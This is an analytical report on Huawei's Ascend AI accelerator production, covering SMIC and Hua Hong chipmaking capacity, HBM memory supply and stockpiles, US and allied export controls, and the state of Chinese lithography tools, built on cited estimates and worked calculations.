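SMIC seems to have started producing a new accelerator die on a new process without TSMC's help, which it had not clearly done before. But no one outside Huawei has shown that SMIC can make hundreds of thousands of these dies, and the version meant for training was still in testing in September 2026. If output of the 950 is low, memory or packaging could also be the cause.

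### Huawei's claims about sales and demand

At the same session in September 2026, Xu said that Ascend "should" have overtaken Nvidia in China, judging by the data Huawei could count. He added that Nvidia's share was hard to measure. Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026) notes that Huawei gave neither a percentage nor its method of counting. This is a company's claim about its main competitor, and it is unclear whether Xu meant units, revenue or computing power.

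Nvidia's accounts make the claim plausible for current sales. In the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026, its data-centre revenue was $89 billion, and less than 1% of that, or under $890 million, came from the H200 accelerators that Washington allowed it to sell to China. Huxiu reports a quoted price of more than 80,000 yuan, or about $11,000, for Huawei's 950PR. At that price, Huawei could match Nvidia's licensed sales by selling roughly 80,000 of them a quarter, and it also sells other models.

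Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, also reported in June that Huawei and Cambricon were set to dominate China's AI server market as Nvidia retreated. But Nvidia's licensed sales don't include smuggled chips or chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Huawei could also lead in new sales without having supplied most of the accelerators already in Chinese data centres.

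Huawei has also gained on Nvidia partly because Nvidia is selling much less. In 2024, Nvidia sold an estimated one million H20s, a model it designed for China. That is about twice as many accelerators as Huawei shipped that year, and more than any estimate of Huawei's 2025 shipments.

Xu said that the supply of Ascend chips fell far short of demand in China, that Huawei was supplying as many as it could produce, and that it had no plans for a general expansion abroad. He urged Huawei's suppliers to work faster and produce more. When a reporter asked how long the shortage would last, he said that global supply and demand might balance around 2029, and that China could take somewhat longer.

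Huawei's admission of a shortage is easier to believe than a claim of success would be, although being sold out is also good advertising. Outside reports support it. The 910C was reported to have sold out, and Reuters' sources said in September that quoted prices for the 950DT had risen by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan. They also said the 950PR had gone from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000. According to Huxiu, expensive memory was pushing prices up, so the increases reflect higher costs as well as scarcity.

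Some customers have turned to other Chinese suppliers. According to the same Reuters report, Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller chip designer, had doubled its shipments to ByteDance, TikTok's owner, to 100,000 accelerators in 2026. Bloomberg's sources said Cambricon had already benefited from Huawei's shortages in 2025. An Ascend count therefore leaves out part of China's accelerator supply, although these companies may compete with Huawei for the same wafers.

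Yu Chengdong, a senior Huawei executive, told reporters on 29 September that Ascend chips and Huawei's phones needed the same advanced chip capacity, and that China's capacity could not keep up with demand. He said there was enough for the phones that Huawei currently planned to ship.

The largest planned systems give an idea of the demand. Huawei is deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 accelerator cards, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026), which carries Huawei's own summary of the September session. If the cards are 950DTs, a full cluster would account for four-fifths of Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. Most of the cards are probably not yet in place, since Xu said 950DT systems would not be available in volume until around the end of the year.

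Liao Heng, HiSilicon's chief scientist, expects China to have six or seven frontier AI laboratories within two years, and said training their models would need infrastructure on about this scale. One such cluster for each laboratory would take 1.5 million to 1.8 million accelerators, at least as many as Huawei plans to produce in 2026.

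## Why did memory become the limit?

Huawei ran short of memory before it ran short of logic dies. It had a large stock of TSMC dies and a growing supply from SMIC, but nearly all of its HBM came from South Korea, and US export controls cut off that supply at the end of 2024. Chinese memory makers had barely started to produce HBM.

Patel and colleagues forecast in September 2025 that Chinese HBM would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026. SMIC could make dies for far more. Even on Morgan Stanley's low estimate of its capacity, SMIC would have about 8,000 wafers a month left after Huawei's phones, enough for about 1.2 million 910Cs a year at a 40% die yield, or about 540,000 at 18%. Patel and colleagues thought Huawei could build more than 5 million in 2026 with unlimited memory. But that would take about 33,000 wafers a month at a 40% yield, over half of the capacity they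 forecast for SMIC, so logic would probably have become the limit before Huawei reached that number.

China's requests in the 2025 trade talks also suggest that memory was the tightest constraint. According to Patel and colleagues, Beijing asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM but not those on lithography tools or access to TSMC.

### How memory makers build a stack

The dies in an HBM stack are DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers and phones. Epoch AI lists the main steps and the tools they need:

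1. The memory maker etches deep, narrow holes into a wafer of DRAM dies and fills them with copper. These vertical connections, called through-silicon vias, will carry data and power between the layers.
2. It glues the wafer to a carrier for support and grinds down the back until the silicon is about 50 micrometres thick.
3. It cuts the wafer into dies and stacks eight or more of them, joining each layer to the next with tiny solder bumps.

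A bad die or a bad joint can ruin the whole stack, so small losses at each layer add up. If every layer has the same chance of success, then:

stack yield = (yield per layer) ^ (number of layers)

For 70% of its eight-layer stacks to work, a manufacturer has to succeed with each layer about 96% of the time. At 84%, only a quarter of the stacks will work.

### Why running a model takes so much bandwidth

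A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the accelerator has to read the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, along with stored results from the text so far. This stage is called decoding, and memory sets its top speed:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ data read per token

The Ascend 950PR has a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second, and the 950DT has 4. If a model had to read 100 gigabytes for each token, the 950PR could produce at most 16 tokens a second for one user, and the 950DT at most 40.

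An accelerator can serve more people by batching, which means reading the weights once and using them for many conversations. With 8-bit weights, each byte read supports about two arithmetic operations per token. Both versions of the 950 can do about a quadrillion operations a second, so the 950PR needs 625 operations per byte to stay busy, or about 310 tokens at once. The 950DT needs only about 125 tokens. Batching only partly solves the problem, because the chip must also read each conversation's own stored results.

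Reading the prompt, a stage called prefill, depends much less on memory speed. The model already has the whole prompt and can process thousands of tokens together, so even slow memory can keep the arithmetic units busy.

### The stockpile of late 2024

After months of press predictions, the US government announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sold 11.4 million stacks directly to Chinese customers, including 7 million between the announcement and the deadline. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to about 13 million. Samsung had struggled to sell its HBM to Western accelerator makers, so Chinese buyers were especially valuable to it.

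The controls probably covered HBM2E, the memory generation that came before HBM3, HBM3E and HBM4. Epoch AI says the Samsung stockpile was mostly HBM2E, and Samsung would have had little reason to rush if it could keep selling that memory. Patel and colleagues, however, describe the controls as covering memory more advanced than HBM2E.

Each 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory in eight 16-gigabyte stacks, so 13 million stacks could supply about 1.6 million 910Cs. Huawei couldn't have built that many, because it didn't get all of the stacks and some packages fail. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the memory went to Huawei and that 80% of packages worked, which would reduce the total to about 1.04 million.

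Epoch AI then subtracts what Huawei had already used by the end of 2025:

| Step | Memory |
|---|---|
| Huawei's share of the stockpile | 166 million GB |
| Used for 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, including packaging losses | 122 million GB |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 45 million GB, enough for 280,000 910Cs |

The remainder depends heavily on Huawei's assumed share. If Huawei got 70% of the stockpile, it would have had enough left for only about 150,000 Ascend 910Cs, compared with about 410,000 if it got 90%.

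### Smuggling after the controls

Some HBM still reached China in 2025. Patel and colleagues say that two companies, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, supplied HBM attached to chips that didn't work, presumably so that buyers could remove the memory and reuse it. By September 2025, they believed this trade had stopped, because the companies' revenues had returned to normal, but they thought other routes could exist.

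Epoch AI describes both companies as Samsung distributors and calls the smuggling alleged. To estimate how much memory was smuggled, it treats any unusually high revenue in their monthly filings as HBM sales, divides that revenue by an assumed price of $15 a gigabyte, and assigns 80% of the resulting memory to Huawei. That would be enough for about 150,000 extra 910Cs from 2025 and 80,000 950DTs from 2026. If 80% of packages work, those chip counts correspond to about $450 million of unexplained revenue in the first year and $180 million in the second.

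Either company's revenue could have risen for legitimate reasons. The assumed price may also be too low, because Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reports that HBM can cost several times more through unofficial channels. At $45 a gigabyte, the same revenue would buy enough HBM for only 50,000 910Cs and 27,000 950DTs. But the method would miss any HBM that reached China through other companies. Epoch AI calls its estimate "highly speculative" and advises readers to treat it as a scenario.

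### CXMT and XMC

CXMT is already a major producer of ordinary DRAM. Reuters reports that it was the fourth-largest DRAM supplier in the second quarter of 2026, with 10% of global revenue, but that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate HBM.

Epoch AI bases its model on SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers CXMT will use for HBM:

| End of year | CXMT's HBM wafers per month | Share of its DRAM capacity | Huawei's assumed share of the HBM |
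|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | not given | not given |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 8.6% | 75% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 13.1% | 70% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 20% | 65% |

Huawei's share falls because Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese chip designers want the same memory. In the model, XMC, a smaller Chinese memory maker, produces a tenth as much as CXMT and supplies all of it to Huawei. By 2030, CXMT could have ten times its end-2026 HBM capacity if it triples its DRAM production and uses over 30% of that production for HBM.

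Most of the growth in memory wafer production in 2026 comes too late for that year's accelerators. Epoch AI assumes five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the accelerator, so wafers started after July only go into accelerators finished in 2027. Including that delay, and treating 30,000 wafers as the year-end rate instead of the average, cuts its estimate of 2026 accelerators with Chinese HBM by three quarters.

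CXMT recently began making small quantities of HBM3E, a more advanced memory, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*, which was first to report it. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* says mass production could follow in 2027.

At the end of October 2026, Reuters' sources said CXMT had sent HBM3E samples to several Chinese chip designers and would start limited production within two months. Only 20% to 30% of its HBM3E worked, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. At those yields, CXMT needs roughly two to three and a half times as many wafers as SK Hynix for the same output. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3, and it will probably cost more than foreign HBM3E.

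CXMT could easily sell those wafers as ordinary memory. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reports that CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about seven times that of a year earlier, helped by a DRAM shortage. The company is going ahead with HBM3E because Chinese accelerator makers can't get enough advanced memory, Reuters' sources said, and the government backs the effort to replace Nvidia's chips.

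### Did the 950DT arrive on time?

The 950DT was in use by the fourth quarter of 2026, as Huawei had planned, but probably only in small numbers. In its April roadmap, Huawei (2026) still scheduled the chip for the fourth quarter. In mid-November, a computing centre built on 950DTs began operating in a southern Chinese coastal city, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. Huawei and several other Chinese companies built the centre for foreign customers.

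The project cost 1 billion yuan. Even if all of that had been spent on 950DTs at the 250,000 yuan each quoted in September, it would have bought only 4,000, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 320,000 for the year.

Huawei's other announcements are less clear about which chip it has delivered. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) reported in September that Huawei's 950 systems were already in commercial use and that a cloud service using 1,024-card clusters would open in China on 30 September. Foreign customers got access on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Both articles refer only to the "Ascend 950". In 2025, Huawei said its 8,192-card Atlas 950 system would use the 950DT and go on sale in the fourth quarter of 2026, but the machine it showed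 in July 2026 had 1,024 cards, Wallstreetcn reports.

CXMT's schedule makes a large number of 950DTs with Chinese HBM less likely. If the company began limited HBM3E production in November or December, very little of it could have reached finished accelerators by the end of the year. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM therefore depends on CXMT and XMC having made plenty of HBM3 earlier in 2026. HBM3 may also be too slow. The 950DT needs 4 terabytes a second from four stacks, or 1 terabyte a second from each, while a standard HBM3 stack delivers about 0.8. Huawei may need faster stacks than CXMT can supply in volume, or it may have to run some chips below their advertised bandwidth.

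### Testing the 2025 forecast

Patel and colleagues predicted that Chinese HBM would support only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026, and that without smuggling, total Ascend production would fall that year from 805,000 in 2025.

Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate has a similar number of chips with Chinese HBM but a much larger total. The last two columns below combine its unit counts with each chip's peak processing power and bandwidth:

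| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | Share of computing power | Share of memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 43% | 31% |
| 910C | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 39% | 36% |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 14% | 25% |
| 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 5% | 8% |

Epoch AI's forecast for Chinese HBM closely matches the 2025 one, but the match is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Epoch AI used SemiAnalysis's wafer estimates without checking them independently. The two forecasts also assume different chips. Patel and colleagues assumed 910Cs with 128 gigabytes each, or 32 to 38 million gigabytes in total. Epoch AI assumes 950DTs with 96 gigabytes each, or 23 million in total. Measured in gigabytes, Huawei is getting less Chinese HBM than was forecast in 2025.

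The prediction that total production would fall was probably wrong. Zhang cites an IDC count of 572,000 Huawei accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026. IDC's figure for all of 2025 was 812,000, according to Wallstreetcn, so Huawei needed 240,000 more in the second half to match that total. But some of the chips shipped in early 2026 could have been made in 2025.

Epoch AI's total includes 1.26 million accelerators that don't use Chinese HBM. About 60% of these are 950PRs with slower memory. Another 22% are 910Cs that use what was left of the 2024 stockpile, which Patel and colleagues had expected to run out by the end of 2025. The remaining 18% use smuggled HBM, which they explicitly excluded from their forecast. Their main mistake was therefore to dismiss slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale use.

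How badly the forecast failed depends on how many 950PRs Huawei has made, which is still uncertain. Without those chips, Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 would be slightly lower than its total for 2025, as Patel and colleagues predicted.

IDC counted 572,000 Huawei accelerators shipped in six months, more than the 430,000 910Cs that Epoch AI expects for the whole year. This suggests that Huawei shipped something besides new 910Cs. The 950DT was not yet on sale, so the other 142,000 or more could be 950PRs, older models or stock from 2025. Huawei may also have had more foreign HBM than Epoch AI thinks.

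### What the slower memory gives up

The 950PR has the same memory capacity as the 910C but half the bandwidth, so a customer would need twice as many 950PRs to get the same total bandwidth. Using more chips also increases the network traffic between them.

The 950PR's bandwidth is more reasonable relative to its computing power. The chip has roughly half the bandwidth and half the computing power of Nvidia's H100, so the two need a similar number of operations per byte to stay busy, 625 for the 950PR and about 590 for the H100. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell, a professional graphics card without HBM, matches the 950PR in bandwidth and 4-bit arithmetic.

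Huawei plans to use the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for decoding, which saves scarce HBM for the work that needs it most. But until the 950DT is widely available, customers have to decode on 910Cs or Nvidia chips, or accept slower answers from the 950PR.

Slower memory is a problem for training too. Leading models now learn partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the results. Patel and colleagues note that most of the computing in this process goes to running the model, and much of that is decoding. Their objection to slower memory still applies to this kind of training, even though it did not predict well how many accelerators Huawei could sell.

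It isn't certain that the 950PR lacks HBM. Huawei calls the chip's memory HiBL 1.0, and Converge Digest described it as a type of HBM when Huawei announced it in 2025. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the memory used in phones, because its bandwidth is low and a purported photograph shows it too far from the compute dies to be HBM. It could also be a custom design from CXMT. If it is Chinese HBM, the 2025 forecast for domestic supply was much too low.

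In September, CXMT announced two new LPDDR5X chips and the start of mass production on its latest DRAM process (Ma 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*). Huawei can avoid the HBM controls by using this kind of memory, but it still has to compete for it with phone makers and other buyers during a DRAM shortage.

### How the limit could shift by 2028

Epoch AI expects memory to hold Huawei back less as CXMT expands, while the performance of its chips becomes a bigger problem. It compares Huawei's production using only Chinese HBM with Nvidia's and splits the gap into two parts:

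gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte

| Year | Usable HBM | Computing power per GB | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 times | 2.7 times | nearly 200 times |
| 2028 | 11 times | 9 times | about 100 times |

Memory is still the larger factor in 2028, though only slightly. The total gap in computing power halves because Huawei's supply of HBM grows much faster than Nvidia's, even though Nvidia gets more computing power from each gigabyte. Measured by memory bandwidth instead, the total gap narrows from 71 times to 32.

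Some of this shift comes from decisions about how much memory to put in each chip. The Ascend 960, which Epoch AI expects Huawei to be making in 2028, has twice the computing power of the 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT. According to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, it also has three times as much memory, so its computing power per gigabyte is a third lower. Nvidia may be moving toward less memory per chip. Early reports gave its Rubin Ultra chip 1 terabyte, but Nvidia is now considering versions with as little as 192 gigabytes because HBM is scarce. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes. If Nvidia kept to 1 terabyte, it could make only about a quarter as many chips from the same memory, and the total gap in 2028 would be closer to 25 times than 100.

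Huawei could also put less memory in each chip and make more chips. It would then need more logic dies for every gigabyte of HBM, and SMIC's wafer capacity could become the limit.

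## Can China equip more fabs without foreign tools?

China can't yet equip a 7nm-class fab (a chip factory) entirely with its own machines. SMIC's advanced lines depend on Dutch, Japanese and American equipment, much of which it bought before export controls tightened and some of which it can still buy. The hardest machine to replace is the immersion scanner, the type of deep ultraviolet (DUV) machine that prints a chip's finest layers. The first Chinese-made immersion scanners reached fabs for testing only in July 2026.

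### The machines in a 7nm-class line

A fab builds each layer of a chip mainly with four kinds of machine. Deposition tools coat the wafer with a thin film, lithography machines (scanners) print a pattern on it, etching tools cut the pattern into the film, and inspection tools check for defects and misalignment.

Multi-patterning increases the need for all four, so SMIC needs more machines for each wafer than a fab with EUV would.

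Reuters reported in March 2026 that SMIC makes its 7nm chips on immersion scanners from ASML. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* says SMIC's 7nm lines widely use ASML's NXT:2000i class and a Nikon model, the NSR-S631E. The leading American suppliers for the other steps are Lam Research in etching, Applied Materials in deposition and KLA in inspection. Japan's Tokyo Electron and the Chinese companies AMEC and Naura also sell etching and deposition tools.

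### How the controls left time to stockpile

Washington began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to block EUV sales to China, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, but DUV machines remained available there for much longer.

Patel and colleagues write that the United States routinely exempts Dutch and Japanese companies from its equipment controls because both countries have their own export-control systems. Japan took nine months to follow the October 2022 US controls on equipment, parts and expert help, and the Netherlands took eleven. The Dutch rules required a licence to export the NXT:2000i and newer immersion lithography machines, but SMIC could keep the machines it already had.

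Patel and colleagues say Chinese companies used these delays to order years' worth of equipment. They say new controls are usually easy to predict, and that Japanese suppliers charged extra for rushed orders. Many key suppliers earned well over 40% of their revenue in China. Japan and the Netherlands had no matching controls on re-exports, so a restricted machine could still reach China through another country.

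Rules aimed at individual plants left another gap. TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* explains that a company could buy equipment for an unlisted plant that made older chips, then move it to another plant in the same group. Such transfers of immersion scanners are hard to police because the same machine can print 28nm and 7nm chips.

ASML could also keep selling its older NXT:1980 scanners. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that these could be shipped to China, even to some SMIC sites, although they were "perfectly capable of 7nm-class logic". The older machines align layers less accurately, which matters more as SMIC adds patterning steps.

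### The rules in late 2026

Chinese chipmakers were still buying large numbers of less advanced DUV machines in July 2026, according to Reuters. In October, ASML said it expected about 20% of its sales for the year to come from China (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML could also still service machines in China, within limits.

The main new restriction on equipment in 2026 applied to Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry group. In April, Freifeld reported for Reuters that the Commerce Department had ordered several equipment companies to stop certain shipments to two Hua Hong plants. Lam, Applied Materials and KLA were believed to be among them. The department issued the orders in letters to individual companies. Such letters take effect faster than a new regulation. The department had also used them in 2022, and later turned those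 restrictions into general rules.

In The Standard's *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said the order would work only if it also covered the toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries. Freifeld notes that Hua Hong might be able to switch to other foreign suppliers or Chinese ones.

Two other US rules have done less to restrict equipment. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 would extend restrictions on listed companies to firms they own at least half of, which could affect Huawei's network of related companies. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends the rule until 10 January 2027. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers remote access to AI chips and foundries' checks on their customers. The summary in Morrison Foerster's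 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists no new equipment controls.

The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would go much further. An amended version would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to anyone in China, Tom's Hardware reports. It would also restrict equipment and servicing for every plant owned by SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching controls before the US applied its own to their companies, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026).

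The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. Supporters had attached it to the annual defence bill, but a senator said it might have to wait until the following year, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The Dutch government was lobbying against it.

### How much advanced capacity does SMIC have?

SMIC doesn't report its 7nm output separately, so all figures for its advanced capacity are outside estimates:

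| Source | Period | Wafers a month | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS's industry source | 2023 | about 12,000 | 7nm only |
| Morgan Stanley | 2025 | 22,000 | 7nm and below |
| Patel and colleagues | end of 2025 | 45,000 | 7nm and below |
| Patel and colleagues | 2026 | 60,000 | 7nm and below |
| Patel and colleagues | 2027 | 80,000 | 7nm and below |

The three highest figures come from SemiAnalysis's own research, and Patel and colleagues call them conservative. The last two are forecasts from September 2025.

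SMIC's revenue provides a rough check on the wafer estimates. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 6.1% from the previous quarter, with 90.8% of sales in China. If SMIC takes six months to process a wafer, those sales came largely from wafers it started early in the year, when SemiAnalysis's estimate was about 45,000 a month. At $10,000 a wafer, that volume would bring in $1.35 billion a quarter, or 42% of SMIC's revenue. Morgan Stanley's estimate of 22,000 a month would bring in $660 million, or 21%.

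The lower share seems more plausible, because SMIC also has many plants that make older kinds of chips. Co-chief executive Zhao Haijun said AI-related demand had pushed revenue above the company's forecast, but the examples he gave were power-management, specialty memory and controller chips. But the check can't rule out the higher estimate. SMIC may not fill all its advanced capacity, and it may charge Huawei less than $10,000 a wafer. Its accounts may also exclude some plants that work with it.

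SMIC could expand a great deal with relatively few scanners:

wafers per month per scanner = wafers exposed per hour × running hours per month ÷ immersion passes per wafer

If a scanner exposes 200 wafers an hour, runs 80% of the time (576 hours a month), and each wafer needs 40 immersion passes, it can support 2,880 wafers a month. Growing from 45,000 to 80,000 wafers a month would then take about 12 more scanners. These are assumed round numbers, and a real fab would need extra machines for development, repeated exposures and repairs. Still, a few dozen stockpiled scanners could cover several years of growth if SMIC also had enough of the other tools.

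### The spread to Hua Hong and Huawei's own fabs

Reuters reported in March 2026 that Huali, Hua Hong's contract chipmaking business, was preparing a 7nm process in Shanghai. SMIC was then the only Chinese company that could make 7nm chips. Huali began developing the process in 2025 with help from Huawei and SiCarrier, a Huawei-backed toolmaker, and planned to be able to make a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. The Chinese AI chip designer Biren was using the line to prepare a test chip.

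Reuters could not determine how Huali had developed the process or who supplied its main machines. STEEL Team and colleagues report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Huali and Hua Hong because the government told it to, which would partly explain how Huali got the process. A licence could save Huali years of development, but Huali would still need to obtain suitable machines and adjust the process to them.

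A few thousand wafers a month would be small next to SMIC's estimated capacity, but at a 35% die yield they could supply most of the Ascend 950s that Epoch AI estimates for 2026. Freifeld's sources say Huawei plans to move part of its AI chip production from SMIC to Hua Hong. Hua Hong's listed foundry company also took closer control of Huali in September, when it completed the share issue for a 97.5% stake (Chen, 2026, *Hua Hong Grace completes Huali Micoelectronics acquisition, state parent raises stake*).

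Huawei is also building its own fabs, and export controls don't cover some of them. Patel and colleagues describe plants staffed by Huawei employees, along with a growing network of related shell companies. They estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up 27% from 2023. That would make Huawei the world's fourth-largest buyer, when it had bought almost nothing in 2022. The estimate dates from autumn 2024, so it was partly a forecast.

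Patel and colleagues' estimates of Huawei's total spending are hard to reconcile. A 27% increase to $7.3 billion implies about $5.7 billion in 2023, or $13 billion over the two years. But they also say that Huawei has bought "over $9B" of tools, to use in its fabs and to take apart and copy. The $9 billion figure may leave out some of the related companies.

It is also unclear how many advanced chips this spending has produced. In 2025, Patel and colleagues cited reports that fabs they believed to be Huawei's could together produce more than SMIC in 2026. Those fabs don't seem to have relieved the capacity shortage that Huawei's Yu Chengdong described in September 2026.

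SiCarrier may prove more important than any single fab because it could supply many of them. Patel and colleagues say that Huawei created it to copy foreign companies' tools and that it recently raised $2.8 billion. Reuters reported that SiCarrier tested its equipment in Shenzhen in 2025, but a test doesn't show that its machines can replace foreign ones at every step of chipmaking.

### How far Chinese lithography has come

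A prototype shows that a machine can work. A qualified tool has passed a fab's tests and can make saleable chips at an acceptable yield. A fleet is enough qualified tools, with parts and engineers to keep them running, to supply whole production lines. Chinese lithography is at different stages for different types of machine:

| Type of machine | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Dry DUV, for coarser layers | in production use, according to its maker |
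| Immersion DUV, for 28nm chips | first five machines delivered for testing in July |
| Immersion DUV, for 7nm-class chips | no known qualified tool |
| EUV | prototype that had not made working chips as of December 2025 |

#### Dry DUV

Dry machines have no water between the lens and the wafer, so they can't print lines as fine as immersion machines can. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) says, according to Ma, that several of its dry machines have worked on production lines for long periods, running over 92% of the time and processing more than 10 million wafers in total. If each machine exposes 100 wafers an hour and SMEE counts every exposure as a wafer processed, 10 million is about 12 years of work for one machine, so a fairly small fleet could have reached that total.

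SMEE also says that over 90% of the key components in its wafer-printing machines are Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). The rest could still stop production if they include a part that no Chinese company can make.

Dry scanners could help even in a 7nm-class fab. With 193 nm light, a numerical aperture of 0.93 and the same k1 of 0.28 as before, a dry scanner can print a pitch of about 116 nm. STEEL Team and colleagues measured pitches of 128 to 148 nm in the Kirin 9030's metal layers from M7 to M11. A good enough Chinese dry scanner could print those layers and leave the immersion scanners free for finer ones.

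#### Immersion DUV

Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology makes China's first production immersion scanners. *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reported in July that the company had delivered its first five machines, which were starting tests at 28nm. SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT were due to receive the first ones. *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* (James, 2026) reported plans for about 20 more in 2027.

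If those 25 machines worked well enough for 7nm-class chips and ran at half the speed assumed for the ASML scanner, each could support 1,440 wafers a month, for a total of 36,000. That is about as much monthly capacity as SemiAnalysis expects SMIC to add between the end of 2025 and 2027. But SMIC would get only part of it, because three companies would share the machines, including CXMT, which makes memory.

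A Chinese lithography machine that passes tests at 28nm could still be too inaccurate for the multi-patterning in N+3. It could help indirectly, though, by freeing ASML scanners in older plants for 7nm work.

Forecasts for commercial use differ by several years. In June 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected China to produce immersion DUV machines on a commercial scale in the mid-2030s, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). The five machines delivered in July are in testing and are not commercial-scale production, though the article treats them as evidence against the forecast. ASML, by comparison, ships more than a hundred immersion scanners a year. If Aishengna delivers 20 machines in 2027 and fabs use them for production, the mid-2030s forecast will look too late.

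A later article, *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026), gives 2038 as the date for a viable Chinese scanner for 7nm-class chips. Epoch AI says only that China probably won't have its own advanced lithography until after 2030. No Chinese immersion scanner has publicly passed tests at 7nm, so any date in that range is mostly a guess about how long it will take to improve the scanners' accuracy and reliability.

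#### EUV

Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV lithography machine in early 2025. The machine nearly filled a factory floor. According to Asia Times, it could generate EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The project had recruited engineers who used to work for Western companies, and Huawei was coordinating the companies and state institutes involved.

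The prototype doesn't show that China can make all the parts. The project used components from older machines and bought others second-hand through middlemen, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’*. It was also having trouble copying the extremely precise mirrors that Germany's Zeiss makes for ASML.

The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. Even if the machine makes a few working chips by then, engineers would still have to make it fast and reliable enough for a fab, then build more machines.

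One analyst puts China's EUV technology at about the stage ASML had reached in 2004, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*. Huawei's original Ascend 910, made on one of TSMC's first EUV processes, came out 15 years later, in 2019. At the same pace, China would have EUV chips in volume around 2040. It could move faster than ASML because it knows the approach works and has experienced engineers and existing machines to learn from. But China can't buy the best parts from suppliers around the world, as ASML could.

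### What would happen if foreign parts and service stopped?

FDD Action (2026), an American advocacy group that supports the MATCH Act, argues that the bill's limits on sales and servicing could make Huawei's existing DUV machines obsolete within a few years because they need constant servicing by their manufacturers. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it on a whole Chinese production line.

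The closest precedent is the loss of official American support in October 2022. SMIC still made the Mate 60's processor in volume in 2023 and introduced N+3 in 2025. Its lines could evidently keep running and improving without that support, perhaps with stockpiled parts or help from elsewhere. But ASML was still servicing scanners in China, so this is weak evidence of how SMIC would manage without ASML's servicing.

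Output could fall before any scanner broke down. Scanners need regular adjustment to keep a chip's layers aligned. If alignment got worse, SMIC might still process as many wafers but get fewer good dies from each. It could move the less accurate machines to coarser layers and take some apart for spares, but either choice would leave fewer scanners for the finest layers.

The speed of the decline would depend on how many machines SMIC lost each year. Starting from 60,000 wafers a month, and assuming that scanners limit output:

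| Share of scanners lost each year | Capacity after three years |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 44,000 wafers a month |
| 30% | about 21,000 wafers a month |

Neither loss rate was measured. If yields held up, even the lower capacity would be more than enough for the Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate, but Huawei would have to make many fewer phone chips. Another type of tool could also wear out first and slow the whole line to its speed.

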